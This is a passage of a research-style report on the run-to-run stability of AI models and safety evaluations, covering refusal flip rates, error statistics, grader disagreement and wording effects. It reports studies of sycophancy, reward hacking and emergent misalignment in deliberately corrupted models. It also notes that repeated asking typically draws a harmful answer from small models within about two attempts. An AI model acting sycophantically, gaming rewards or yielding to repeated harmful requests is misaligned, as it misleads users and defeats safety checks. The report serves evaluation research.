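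A claim of stability has to name the task, because a model can be stable on one task and less stable on another. Gemini 3.8 Flash's switching point on the gamble had a standard deviation of only 0.002 tokens, but the model flipped on 10.2% of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions over four runs and on 22.8% of the workplace tasks over five runs.

Factual work provides simpler examples of stable errors. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked three models to select the genes in an experiment's results that met a statistical threshold. The models gave almost the same list on every run. Some of those lists shared no genes with the list from DESeq2, a standard statistics program, because the model had returned either nothing or the wrong genes.

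*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined whether chatbots' answers changed from day to day. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and checked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand, including ones about voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases". Other problems recurred, such as presenting outdated information as current, or describing rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

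This design supports only the claim that chatbots sometimes changed their answers materially over ten weeks. It can't establish how often chatbots in general do this, because 22 questions are too few and Full Fact chose them for their public importance. Daily questioning also can't separate random variation from the effect of an update to the chatbot. Some changes may also be correct, since an answer should change when the policy it describes changes.

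### Training a model to agree with itself

The models compared so far differ in many ways besides stability. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute changed consistency deliberately. They trained copies of seven open models, each with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in four specific ways. They then trained these copies to be more consistent and measured the bad behaviour again.

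The seven methods tested all make a model's answers consistent without telling it the right answer. One method samples three answers to a prompt and trains the model on the answer it assigned the highest probability. Another trains the model to respond the same way whether or not the prompt contains a misleading hint.

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, behaves badly in general. The most effective methods reduced each in about three-quarters or more of the experiments. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better. In the sycophancy test, a user gave a wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem and asked whether it was right, and models trained for consistency became more likely to say yes.

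Africa and Mani explain part of this mathematically. A method that picks the highest-scoring of several answers increases bad behaviour if bad answers tend to score higher, and reduces it if they tend to score lower. Suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic, meaning they agree with the user's mistake, and the method picks one of three. If sycophantic answers always score higher, the method picks an honest answer only when all three are honest, so 87.5% of the training examples will be sycophantic (1 − 0.5³). If they always score lower, only 12.5% will be.

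Training a model on its own answers reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment even when the researchers did not select among those answers, so selection was not the main reason for the improvements. Africa and Mani's broader explanation is that consistency training tends to remove bad behaviour that is already unstable and strengthen bad behaviour that is stable. The experiments used deliberately corrupted models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other models. They are still the most direct evidence that greater consistency can make a model either safer or less safe.

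If a law rewarded consistency, developers would have a reason to train for it, and that training could entrench harmful behaviour as well as good behaviour. A test at a single point in time would miss this, so a developer would need to measure harmful behaviour before and after the training.

### What would settle both questions

Researchers could settle much of the dispute by following the same model families over time and recording stability and harm on the same runs. They would give each new version the same prompts several times, at both low and high effort, and sort the prompts by whether the results were always safe, mixed, or always unsafe.

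If instability is disappearing, the share of prompts that get both safe and unsafe answers across repeated runs should fall from version to version, both on prompts drawn from ordinary use and on prompts that earlier models failed. If more stable models are also safer, most of the prompts that stop getting mixed answers should get safe answers every time. If many of them get unsafe answers every time, a more dangerous model would do better under a consistency requirement.

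The test would need about 435 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the mixed share from 10% to 5%, at the 5% significance level, if researchers treated the two sets of results as separate samples. Kelly and colleagues have enough prompts, 544, but they measure errors on easy questions, not harm. Li and colleagues measure harm, but with only 110 tasks. Those tasks are public, so others can repeat the test but developers can also train on them, whereas Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their prompts private.

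Full Fact plans further reports over the coming year and promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full. Full Fact would also need to ask each question several times on the same day to tell the effect of a model update from random variation.

Even a long series of such tests would leave the cause uncertain, because newer models tend to be both more capable and more stable, and either change could affect how much harm they do. Separating the two effects would take experiments like Africa and Mani's on current commercial models, comparing a copy trained for consistency with an otherwise identical one. For closed models, only the developers can run those experiments or give others the access to run them.

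## How far one run of a safety test can be trusted

Safety tests usually give a model each prompt once and count the failures. If the model would answer some prompts differently when asked again, the count depends partly on chance. Larsen's refusal study, the source of the earlier flip rate example, was designed to measure how much the count varies for this reason.

### Refusals that change from run to run

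Larsen took 491 harmful requests from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two standard collections, and put them to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which makes 70,080 answers. A grader classified each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the grader, the flip rates were:

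| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Many of these changes were between a refusal and a hedged answer. Counting partial help as a refusal lowered the average flip rate over all 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance lowered the rate to 17.8%. Some of the remaining flips came from the grader, not the model.

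The unstable requests were mostly about copyright. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers have the same classification. By that standard, 89.3% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of 118 hacking requests and none of 15 requests about self-harm. The breakdown is approximate because Larsen sorted the requests by keyword. The unstable requests in just three categories add up to about 132, more than the 125 reported for Llama 3.1 8B as a whole. Still, the breakdown suggests that models are least consistent where people also disagree about what counts as harm. Quoting a song is a different kind of failure from explaining how to break into a computer, so a regulator would need the flip rate for each category.

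All four models are small and date from 2024 and 2025, and Larsen warns that larger ones may behave differently. The nearest comparison among frontier models is the workplace test by Li and colleagues, in which DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash had mixed results on many tasks. Stability depended on the kind of task in that test too. When the request itself didn't conflict with a safety boundary, GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts for 96.4% of tasks that involved handling files, but for only 65.6% of those that involved messages, tickets or calendars. Because those were ordinary requests, the figures don't show how often frontier models refuse a plainly harmful request on one attempt and comply on another.

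### Why the majority answer is the wrong standard

Larsen tested whether one run is enough by checking how often it matched the most common classification of the same request. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a different model as the grader, a single run matched the majority of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. When the temperature was fixed and the standard was the majority of five runs, a single run matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. Using three runs at temperature 1 raised the match rate to 94.8%. Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

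These percentages slightly overstate the reliability of a single run, because that run is included in the majority it is compared with. Even if a model refused or complied at random, with equal probability, one run would match the majority of five 69% of the time.

A bigger problem is that a model can be unsafe even when most of its runs are safe. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a request on 40% of runs and refuses on the other 60%. The majority result is a refusal, so a run that reveals the harmful answer counts as a mistake by the test. In a similar example from Larsen, a request for harmful instructions got full compliance on 8 runs, partial help on 9 and a refusal on 3. Partial help was the most common result, but the model complied fully 40% of the time.

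If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 40% of the time, adding runs makes a majority rule less likely to fail the model on that request. The chance that most runs are harmful is 40% with one run, 32% with five and 17% with 21. But someone who keeps asking will soon get the harmful answer. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request in which the model complied fully at least once, and estimated that it typically took two attempts.

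Testing at temperature zero can have much the same effect as a majority vote. If the decision depends on a single token, a model that would comply on 40% of runs at temperature 1 refuses every time at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which temperature zero also changes the average score. If a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from one-third to certainty, it gets 67% right on average. At temperature zero, it correctly answers every question on which its chance was above half and misses the rest, so its score rises to 75%.

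A safety rule would do better to target failure rates. One run per prompt gives an imprecise estimate of the average failure rate across prompts, but the estimate is unbiased because a prompt that fails 40% of the time contributes 0.4 expected failures per run, however many times the tester runs it.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) concludes that tests with one to three runs systematically underestimate risk. Broadwater gave about 225 safety prompts to GPT-4o and three smaller open models, first three times each and then up to 100 times. In the short test, 81.7% of the combinations of model and prompt had no failures, but many of these prompts failed occasionally in the longer test. This is expected, because a prompt that fails 20% of the time has a 51% chance of passing three runs in a row. A test with few runs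 therefore underestimates how many prompts can ever fail, but if the runs are independent, it does not underestimate the average failure rate. That average was 14.4% in the short test. All of those failures came from 18.3% of the combinations, which must have failed on about 79% of their runs on average, so most of the failures were already quite consistent.

### Two sources of error in an average

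An average failure rate can be wrong because the tester happened to choose unusually risky or safe prompts, or because the model happened to do unusually well or badly on them. Miller's paper, written at Anthropic, applied the standard formula for combining these errors to tests of language models. For n prompts with K runs each, it is

(standard error)² = B/n + W/(nK)

where B is the between-prompt variance and W is the within-prompt variance. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the test result and the true rate, and about 95% of results fall within two standard errors of it. In a test that each run either passes or fails, B is the variance of the prompts' failure rates, and W is the average of p(1 − p) over the prompts. Together they equal P(1 − P), where P is the average failure rate.

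Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on a test with 500 prompts, and 70% of the variance lies between prompts. The total variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, so B is 0.03325 and W is 0.01425. If the tester wants to know the failure rate on all prompts of this kind, both terms count. If only these 500 prompts matter, their selection can't cause an error, and B/n drops out. In percentage points, the standard errors are:

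| Runs per prompt | All prompts of this kind | Only these 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Unlimited | 0.82 | 0 |

Running each of 500 prompts ten times instead of once barely reduces the uncertainty about how the model would do on prompts outside the test. The standard error is still 0.83 points, whereas running 5,000 different prompts once each would bring it down to 0.31. A tester who treated the 5,000 repeated runs as independent observations would wrongly calculate 0.31 for them too.

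The 70% in this example is close to what researchers have measured for programming problems. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 recent problems five times each under two versions of the instructions. For the median model, about 74% of the variance lay between problems. On average, a model solved all five runs or failed all five in 80% of cases. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and the most variable model's by 23%.

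Coding problems differ from harmful requests, and the researchers set most of the models to a temperature of 0.3. A higher temperature would probably increase the within-prompt share, as would prompts on which models succeed about half the time. The size of the test also matters. In Li and colleagues' test, DeepSeek's mixed results imply a standard error of about 3 points for a single run of the same 110 tasks, not counting uncertainty from how the researchers chose the tasks.

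New prompts cost more than new runs, because somebody has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per prompt that gives the most precise result for a fixed budget:

K = √(W/B × cost of a new prompt / cost of a run)

In the example, W/B is 0.43. If a new prompt costs 25 times as much as a run, the best choice is about three runs per prompt, and if it costs 100 times as much, six or seven. A tester needs at least two runs per prompt to estimate W, because with one run, a prompt that always fails looks the same as one that happened to fail this time.

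### These prompts, or all prompts like them

The two columns of standard errors correspond to accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on all similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. A single run gives the same estimate of both, but the margins of error differ.

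Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on three sets of questions: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). A common way to calculate the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the questions' scores by the square root of the number of questions. They found that this method gives valid confidence intervals for generalized accuracy but makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy much too wide. In the 500-prompt example with ten runs, it would give a standard error of 0.83 points for both, but the correct figure for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed set of prompts, is 0.17.

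Generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression, estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but they rely on more assumptions about the questions. They can also separate the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data on penguins and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each penguin question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between penguin questions. Repeating each question would therefore help more on the logic test than on the penguin test, even though the average scores were about the same.

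The right measure for a safety rule depends on the rule's purpose. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares benchmark accuracy to a driving theory test with published questions, where the aim is to learn those particular answers. A law might list 500 requests that every model has to refuse, and repeated runs would then show quite precisely whether a model complies. A law meant to protect the public from harmful answers in general needs an estimate that generalizes beyond the requests tested. Even that estimate applies only to prompts similar to those in the test, and people who collect harmful requests rarely sample them at random from any population.

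The standard error formula can also understate uncertainty when a test has few prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using the usual standard errors for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In the extreme case, a test of 50 prompts with no failures has an estimated standard error of zero, although a model with a 5% failure rate would produce that result 8% of the time.

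### Rankings that reverse

Repeating a test helps more when the aim is to compare two models. If both answer the same prompts, a risky prompt tends to raise both failure rates, so much of the variation between prompts cancels out when one rate is subtracted from the other, but the variation between runs does not. Wang compared pairs of models across many tests and found that variation between runs was usually the larger source of error in these differences.

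His example is HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. If a tester ignores that two models answered the same questions, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Either comparing the models question by question or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

*Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) is a small study of how repeated runs affect model rankings. The researchers gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They ran each of the four conditions three times at a temperature of 0.7, which produced 12 single-run rankings. In 10 of the 12, at least one pair of models was in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs.

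That result is less alarming than it sounds. A ranking of the eight models counted as unstable if any one of its 28 pairs was reversed, even if the two models were nearly equal. The researchers also tested whether other models differed significantly from Grok-4, the most accurate, and reached the same conclusions with one run as with three. Using three runs instead of one reduced the standard error by only about 5%. They recommend at least two runs because two removed about 83% of the reversals, but the three-run ranking they treated as correct was partly based on those same two runs.

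Safety rankings can also change between runs of the same test. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes two tests of the same four saved model versions, with one greedy answer to each of 200 prompts. In one test, the versions gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe answers. The other test, with identical settings, ranked them in a different order. One version had a low failure rate in one test but not in the other, nor when the researchers collected eight answers per prompt.

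Repeating a test does not always separate models with similar scores. Zhou and colleagues ran each problem five times and still could not tell apart 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking, because they had too few problems.

Claims about how many runs are enough can also be misleading. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) concludes that ten runs make a safety score stable to within about a point. For a group of safe models, scores were typically 8.3 points out of 100 away from the ten-run average after one run, and 0.9 points away after nine. But the ten-run average includes those nine runs, and leaving one run out of an average of ten always moves it by a ninth of that run's distance from the average. The 0.9 is therefore just 8.3 divided by nine. If the runs are independent, a ten-run average would typically be about 2.8 points from the long-run score, which matters because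 the researchers want to detect differences as small as 5 points.

The formula assumes that chance affects each prompt separately. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of a test of 95 agent tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. At that average, chance affecting each task separately could produce a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points. With only 23 runs, the difference could be a coincidence, but a busy server or a failed online tool could also have affected many tasks at once. Spreading repeated runs over several days would help reveal such shared causes.

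### What one run can support

How many runs a claim needs depends on whether it concerns an average, a particular prompt or a comparison:

| Claim | Is one run per prompt enough? | What further runs add |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails on about 5% of requests like these | Yes, with several hundred suitable prompts | A slightly smaller margin of error |
| It fails on about 5% of exactly these requests | For the estimate, but not for its margin of error | Two or three runs give the margin, and more shrink it quickly |
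| It can give a harmful answer to this request | Yes, if the run produces one and the grader is right | How often it does so |
| It almost never gives a harmful answer to this request | No | A limit on the failure rate, which may take hundreds of runs |
| One version is safer than another | Only if the difference is large | The ability to detect smaller differences on the same prompts |
| The model's answers are consistent | No | At least two runs are necessary to observe any disagreement |

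A tester with a small budget could run every prompt once and repeat only those that gave worrying results. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety test for emotional-support chatbots, treats a low score from a single run as a hypothesis to be confirmed or withdrawn after more runs. Repeating the whole test five times showed that a stable middle score could hide an unstable result on a point critical to safety.

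Repeating only the failed prompts is a reasonable way to find persistent weaknesses, but it distorts the failure rate. If a model has a 5% chance of failing each of 500 prompts, about 25 will fail on the first run. If the tester reruns those 25 and drops the ones that now pass, one or two will remain, and the reported failure rate will be about 0.25%. To estimate the average failure rate from repeated runs, the tester has to also repeat the prompts that passed, and count every run.

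## How much variation comes from the grader and the wording

The verdict on a prompt can flip because the model answers differently on another run, or because the grader classifies the same answer differently. If a model refuses a set of harmful requests on every run, but the grader misclassifies 3% of refusals at random, the verdicts over five runs will disagree on 14% of those requests (1 − 0.97⁵). The developer would then fail a rule that allowed a flip rate of 10%, because of the grader's mistakes. Grader errors like these caused some of the flips in Larsen's refusal study. The wording of the questions can also distort the result.

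### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for working out how much each part of a test contributes to the variation in its scores. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book. Suppose several graders score the same answers under several wordings of the grading instructions, and repeat the scoring a few times. The scores may differ for these reasons:

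- Some answers are better than others, which is the difference the test should measure.
- One grader, or one wording of the instructions, gives lower scores to everything.
- Graders or wordings disagree about which answers are worse. Statisticians call this an interaction, here between answers and graders or between answers and wordings.
- The same grader, with the same instructions, gives the same answer a different score on another run.

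The method estimates how much variance comes from each source. In the simplest design, every grader scores every answer under every wording. If each grader saw different answers, a strict grader would look the same as one who happened to get bad answers.

The dependability coefficient is the share of the total variance that reflects real differences between the answers:

Φ = S / (S + E)

S is the variance between answers, and E is the error variance from all other sources. A coefficient of 1 means the scores contain no error.

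Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a worked example from language teaching. Three AI models score 120 requests that learners of English wrote to a professor, asking for more time. Each model uses four wordings of the same marking scheme, five times each. Kishore simulated the data, so the numbers illustrate the method and do not describe any real grader. S is 1.089, and with w wordings, g graders and r runs the error variance is

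E = 0.105/w + 0.231/g + 0.081/(wg) + 0.108/(wgr)

The first two terms come from the wordings and the graders, the third from particular combinations of the two, and the last from repeated runs. More runs shrink only the last term. A tester who can afford four gradings per answer could spend them in several ways:

| Wordings | Graders | Runs | Error variance | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
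| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.444 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.305 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.215 | 0.84 |

A single grading has a dependability of 0.67, and repeating it four times with the same grader and wording hardly improves that. Using two graders with two wordings each improves it much more at the same cost. The usual check of agreement between runs would not have revealed this problem, because the single grader's scores agreed at about 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement.

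A grader with a high coefficient can still be wrong. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into all three simulated graders, but not into the human ones. The combined scores still passed the usual checks of agreement with people, and only a separate test for the effect of length revealed the bias.

The coefficient also depends on how much the items compared differ. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a study of which brands chatbots recommend, found a reliability of 0.96 at five runs when comparing answers to 250 different questions. When comparing five versions of one question about gifts, it found a reliability of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.52). Żatuchin had earlier recommended fixed numbers of runs, but withdrew them after finding that he had mistakenly calculated them from synthetic data. His revised method uses a small pilot test instead. A reliability of 0.80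 requires a number of runs equal to four times the ratio of the variance between runs to the variance between prompts.

The coefficient is an awkward target for safety rules because it can be low even when the grader seldom errs. This can happen when nearly all of a model's answers are safe, since there is then little real difference to detect. If a rule limits the failure rate, the standard error of that rate is more useful, and generalizability theory can also provide it.

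### Grading the same safety answers again

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the theory to AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, which paid Messing's salary for the work. Messing took 36 of the test's demonstration prompts and the responses of four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, then dropped three refusals, leaving 141 prompt-response pairs. Three AI graders classified each response as safe or unsafe, using up to five wordings of the grading prompt and up to eight repetitions.

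Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Disagreement about particular responses added 16.7%, and the graders' different reactions to the wording of the grading prompt added 12.4%. The wording alone and repeated grading each accounted for less than 0.5%.

Using three graders and three grading prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but cost nine times as much. The full design, with five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions, cost 120 times as much as the simplest one and reduced the error by only a further 5%. Without spending more, a tester could still cut the error by 9% by grading fewer responses with more graders.

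The 141 responses appear to have stayed the same throughout, so the eight repetitions regraded the same answers rather than collecting new ones from the model. The study therefore shows that grading an answer eight times isn't worth the effort, but not whether running the model eight times would be.

Three graders are also a small sample of all possible graders. When Messing left out each in turn, the combined share of the three grader-related sources ranged from 68% to 83%, so the general finding doesn't depend on one unusual grader, though the exact percentages might. The percentages don't describe the error in AILuminate's published scores, because MLCommons now uses a single deterministic grader that it trained itself. That removes the variation, but the grader can still be consistently too strict or too lenient.

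*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the models' answers as well as the grading. Five models answered each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, ten times. The same five models then graded all the answers on a scale from 1 to 10. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the estimated variance between runs was 0.000, while the variance in graders' strictness was about 0.43, or a standard deviation of about two-thirds of a point. For the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance was 0.27 between runs and 0.95 between graders.

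With one run and one grader, differences in grader strictness accounted for more than 94% of the variance in every model's average score. Qwen ranked itself joint first, while the other four graders all ranked it last. Adding questions would not have removed the effect of strictness, because a strict grader would also mark the new questions strictly.

These scores measure quality, and two answers of equal quality may differ in whether they refuse a request, so a variance of zero here is only weak evidence that refusals are stable. Repeated grading also contributed little variance in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which reports that the variance between graders was about 13 times the variance between two runs of the same grader.

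Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the grading among the graders, which requires no more gradings than using one grader. With five gradings per question, using a single grader produced a different top model than using the full panel in 51% of simulated tests, compared with 20% under rotation. Rotation evens out differences in strictness, but it can't remove a bias that all the graders share.

A regulator could also require every developer to use the same grader or fixed panel of graders. In Kishore's example, treating the three graders as the official panel raises the dependability of the largest single-run design from 0.90 to 0.96, because disagreement with other possible graders no longer counts as error. Developers would then face the same standard, but the regulator would have to set the limit to suit that grader or panel. A model could fail a 5% limit under a strict grader that counts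 7% of its answers as harmful, yet pass under a lenient one that counts 4%.

### When the grading policy changes its wording

Safety graders usually classify answers according to a written policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether rewording that policy changes the verdicts. They gave graders up to 500 records of AI agents at work, with a policy for judging whether each agent had behaved safely. They then restructured the policy's sentences, replaced words with synonyms, or moved its exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, such as its scope and the level of risk it allowed.

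Each grader also judged every record three times under the original policy. The researchers subtracted the disagreement between these reruns from the disagreement after rewording to find how many extra verdict flips the rewording caused. A separate test replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts.

| Grader | Disagreement between reruns | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
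|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts flipped on 7% to 9% of records after rewording, but nearly as many flipped in reruns with nothing changed, so little of the flipping can be attributed to the wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model of the five, flipped no more often after rewording than in reruns. The other three were clearly sensitive to wording. The researchers' summary gives 9.1% as the largest effect, but their detailed results show 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when the sentences were restructured.

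In Weng and colleagues' results, the lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any equivalent rewrite did, and almost all of its changes were in the expected direction. These figures don't support their conclusion that graders react to meaningless and meaningful changes with "comparable strength".

GPT-5.6 Sol was also rated "fragile" because 31% of its flips were on clear cases after rewrites that preserved the meaning. But three of the five kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning, and about half the relevant cases were clear, so about 30% of flips would fall into this group if they were spread evenly. The rating therefore probably reflects ordinary variation between runs rather than sensitivity to wording.

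That variation still matters, because GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the workplace test by Li and colleagues. If the grader's errors were random, a 6.3% disagreement between gradings would give a perfectly stable model mixed results on about 15% of tasks over five runs. The true figure is probably lower, because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases.

A grader also needs to be tested with the policy it will apply. Of the four smaller graders, GPT-5.4-mini had the fewest excess flips under the first policy and the most under a second.

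### The dispute over sensitivity to wording

Researchers disagree about how much a question's wording changes a model's answers. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues asked models the same questions in many formats, varying details such as separators, spacing and capital letters. Accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Messing and others still cite this figure.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute much of this sensitivity to rigid scoring. They gave seven models six tests, with 12 versions of the instructions for each, and scored the results in two ways. The rigid method compared the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers, or looked for exact wording. The flexible method used another AI model to judge whether the answer meant the same as the correct one.

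On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Flexible scoring reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. The reported range of 17 points under flexible scoring is impossible with so small a deviation over 12 versions, and may be a misprint for 1.7. On mathematics, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results without an AI grader.

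Messing's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, show how scoring can inflate the apparent effect of wording. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so models wrote longer answers and the software cut many of them off. If Messing had counted the cut-off answers as wrong, wording would have explained 70% of the variance.

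Unclear instructions also increase variation. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) gave small models ten wordings of each task. On multiple-choice questions, results typically varied by 20% to 30% across wordings when the prompt barely explained the task, but by only 2% to 3% when it gave clear instructions.

But a stable average can hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of the answers, and only 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 wordings. That is a flip rate of 27%, in the terms used for repeated runs. On graduate-level science questions, the flip rate was 48%.

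Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded the questions themselves and found the same pattern in 13 mostly older models. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points. GPT-4.1's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 94.0% to an average of 89.7%, but it got 15% of the problems right in some wordings and wrong in others. Some of this may be due to faulty rewordings. Most of the stronger models lost four to six points on this test, which would also happen if about one rewording in twenty had changed the problem.

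Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report a much larger effect with flexible scoring. They tested eight open models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on about 20 rewordings of each problem. On average, best-case accuracy was 74.7 percentage points higher than worst-case accuracy. A problem counts towards best-case accuracy if the model solves at least one version, and towards worst-case accuracy only if it solves every version. The gap is therefore the share of problems that a model solved in some wordings but not others, rather than the difference in accuracy between a good wording and a bad one.

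Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4% on the original school mathematics problems and 38.2% in the worst case. If a model's errors were independent and it had a 95% chance of solving each of 20 versions of a problem, it would solve all 20 only 36% of the time, so Phi-4 may have done nearly as well on most rewordings as on the originals. But across all the models and tests, models got 48.9% of their previously correct answers wrong when a problem was broken into a series of questions, compared with 11.7% when blank space was added. No person checked that the rewordings kept the original meaning, and a series of questions may leave it unclear which one to answer.

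Thakur and colleagues ran each version once at temperature zero and assumed that this removed variation between runs, but it often doesn't. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, also used one run, but they acknowledge that their estimate of the effect of wording includes any variation between runs. In their tests, the most harmful paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.4 points on average, and GPT-5's by 5.7 points when it did little reasoning. Typing errors lowered accuracy even more, by up to 6.5 points, and misplaced spaces by up to 9.3 points.

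*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measured models' choices rather than their accuracy. Models had to decide whether to attend first to a living being or an object. Across 262 reworded prompts, none of the four models checked showed a statistically reliable change in its average choice.

Much of the dispute thus comes from measuring different things. With clear instructions and flexible scoring, rewording usually has little effect on a strong model's average score, but it can still change the result on particular questions, as the prompt families in *Humanity's First Exam* also showed. Rewording is therefore fairly unlikely to affect whether a model meets a limit on its average failure rate, but it can undermine a claim that the model will refuse one particular request, as Angell and colleagues showed by rewording requests.

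### What a test report must contain

To separate the model's variation from the test's, a tester has to change one thing at a time:

| What the tester repeats or changes | What stays the same | What disagreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| The grading | The model's answer, the grader and its instructions | The grader's inconsistency |
| The grader | The model's answer and the instructions | Differences between graders |
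| The wording of the grading instructions | The model's answer and the grader | Sensitivity to the instructions, plus the grader's inconsistency |
| The model's run | The prompt, the grader and its instructions | The model's variation, plus the grader's inconsistency |
| The wording of the prompt | The model, the grader and its instructions | Sensitivity to the prompt, plus variation between runs and the grader's inconsistency |

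Suppose a model answers every prompt twice, and the verdicts differ on 9% of prompts. The tester then has the same grader classify the first set of answers again, and 6% of the verdicts change. If the grader's errors are random, the share m of prompts on which the model really changed its behaviour satisfies

0.09 = m(1 − 0.06) + 0.06(1 − m)

which gives m = 3.4%. Most of the apparent instability came from the grader. To make this calculation, a reader needs the number of runs and the number of gradings per answer as separate figures. A report that says only that the tester "repeated the evaluation five times" could mean either.

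The report should also include the information that would let somebody else check the result. The checklist by Kishore and the "Judge Card" that Weng and colleagues propose for describing graders suggest most of these items:

- the exact wording of all the prompts and grading instructions, and how the tester established that different versions mean the same
- the version and settings of the model and of each grader, with the dates of the test
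- every answer and every verdict, so that others can grade the same answers again
- the estimated variance from each source, with a confidence interval
- how often the graders agreed with people, including on answers where the graders agreed with one another
- what the tester did with verdicts that the software couldn't read

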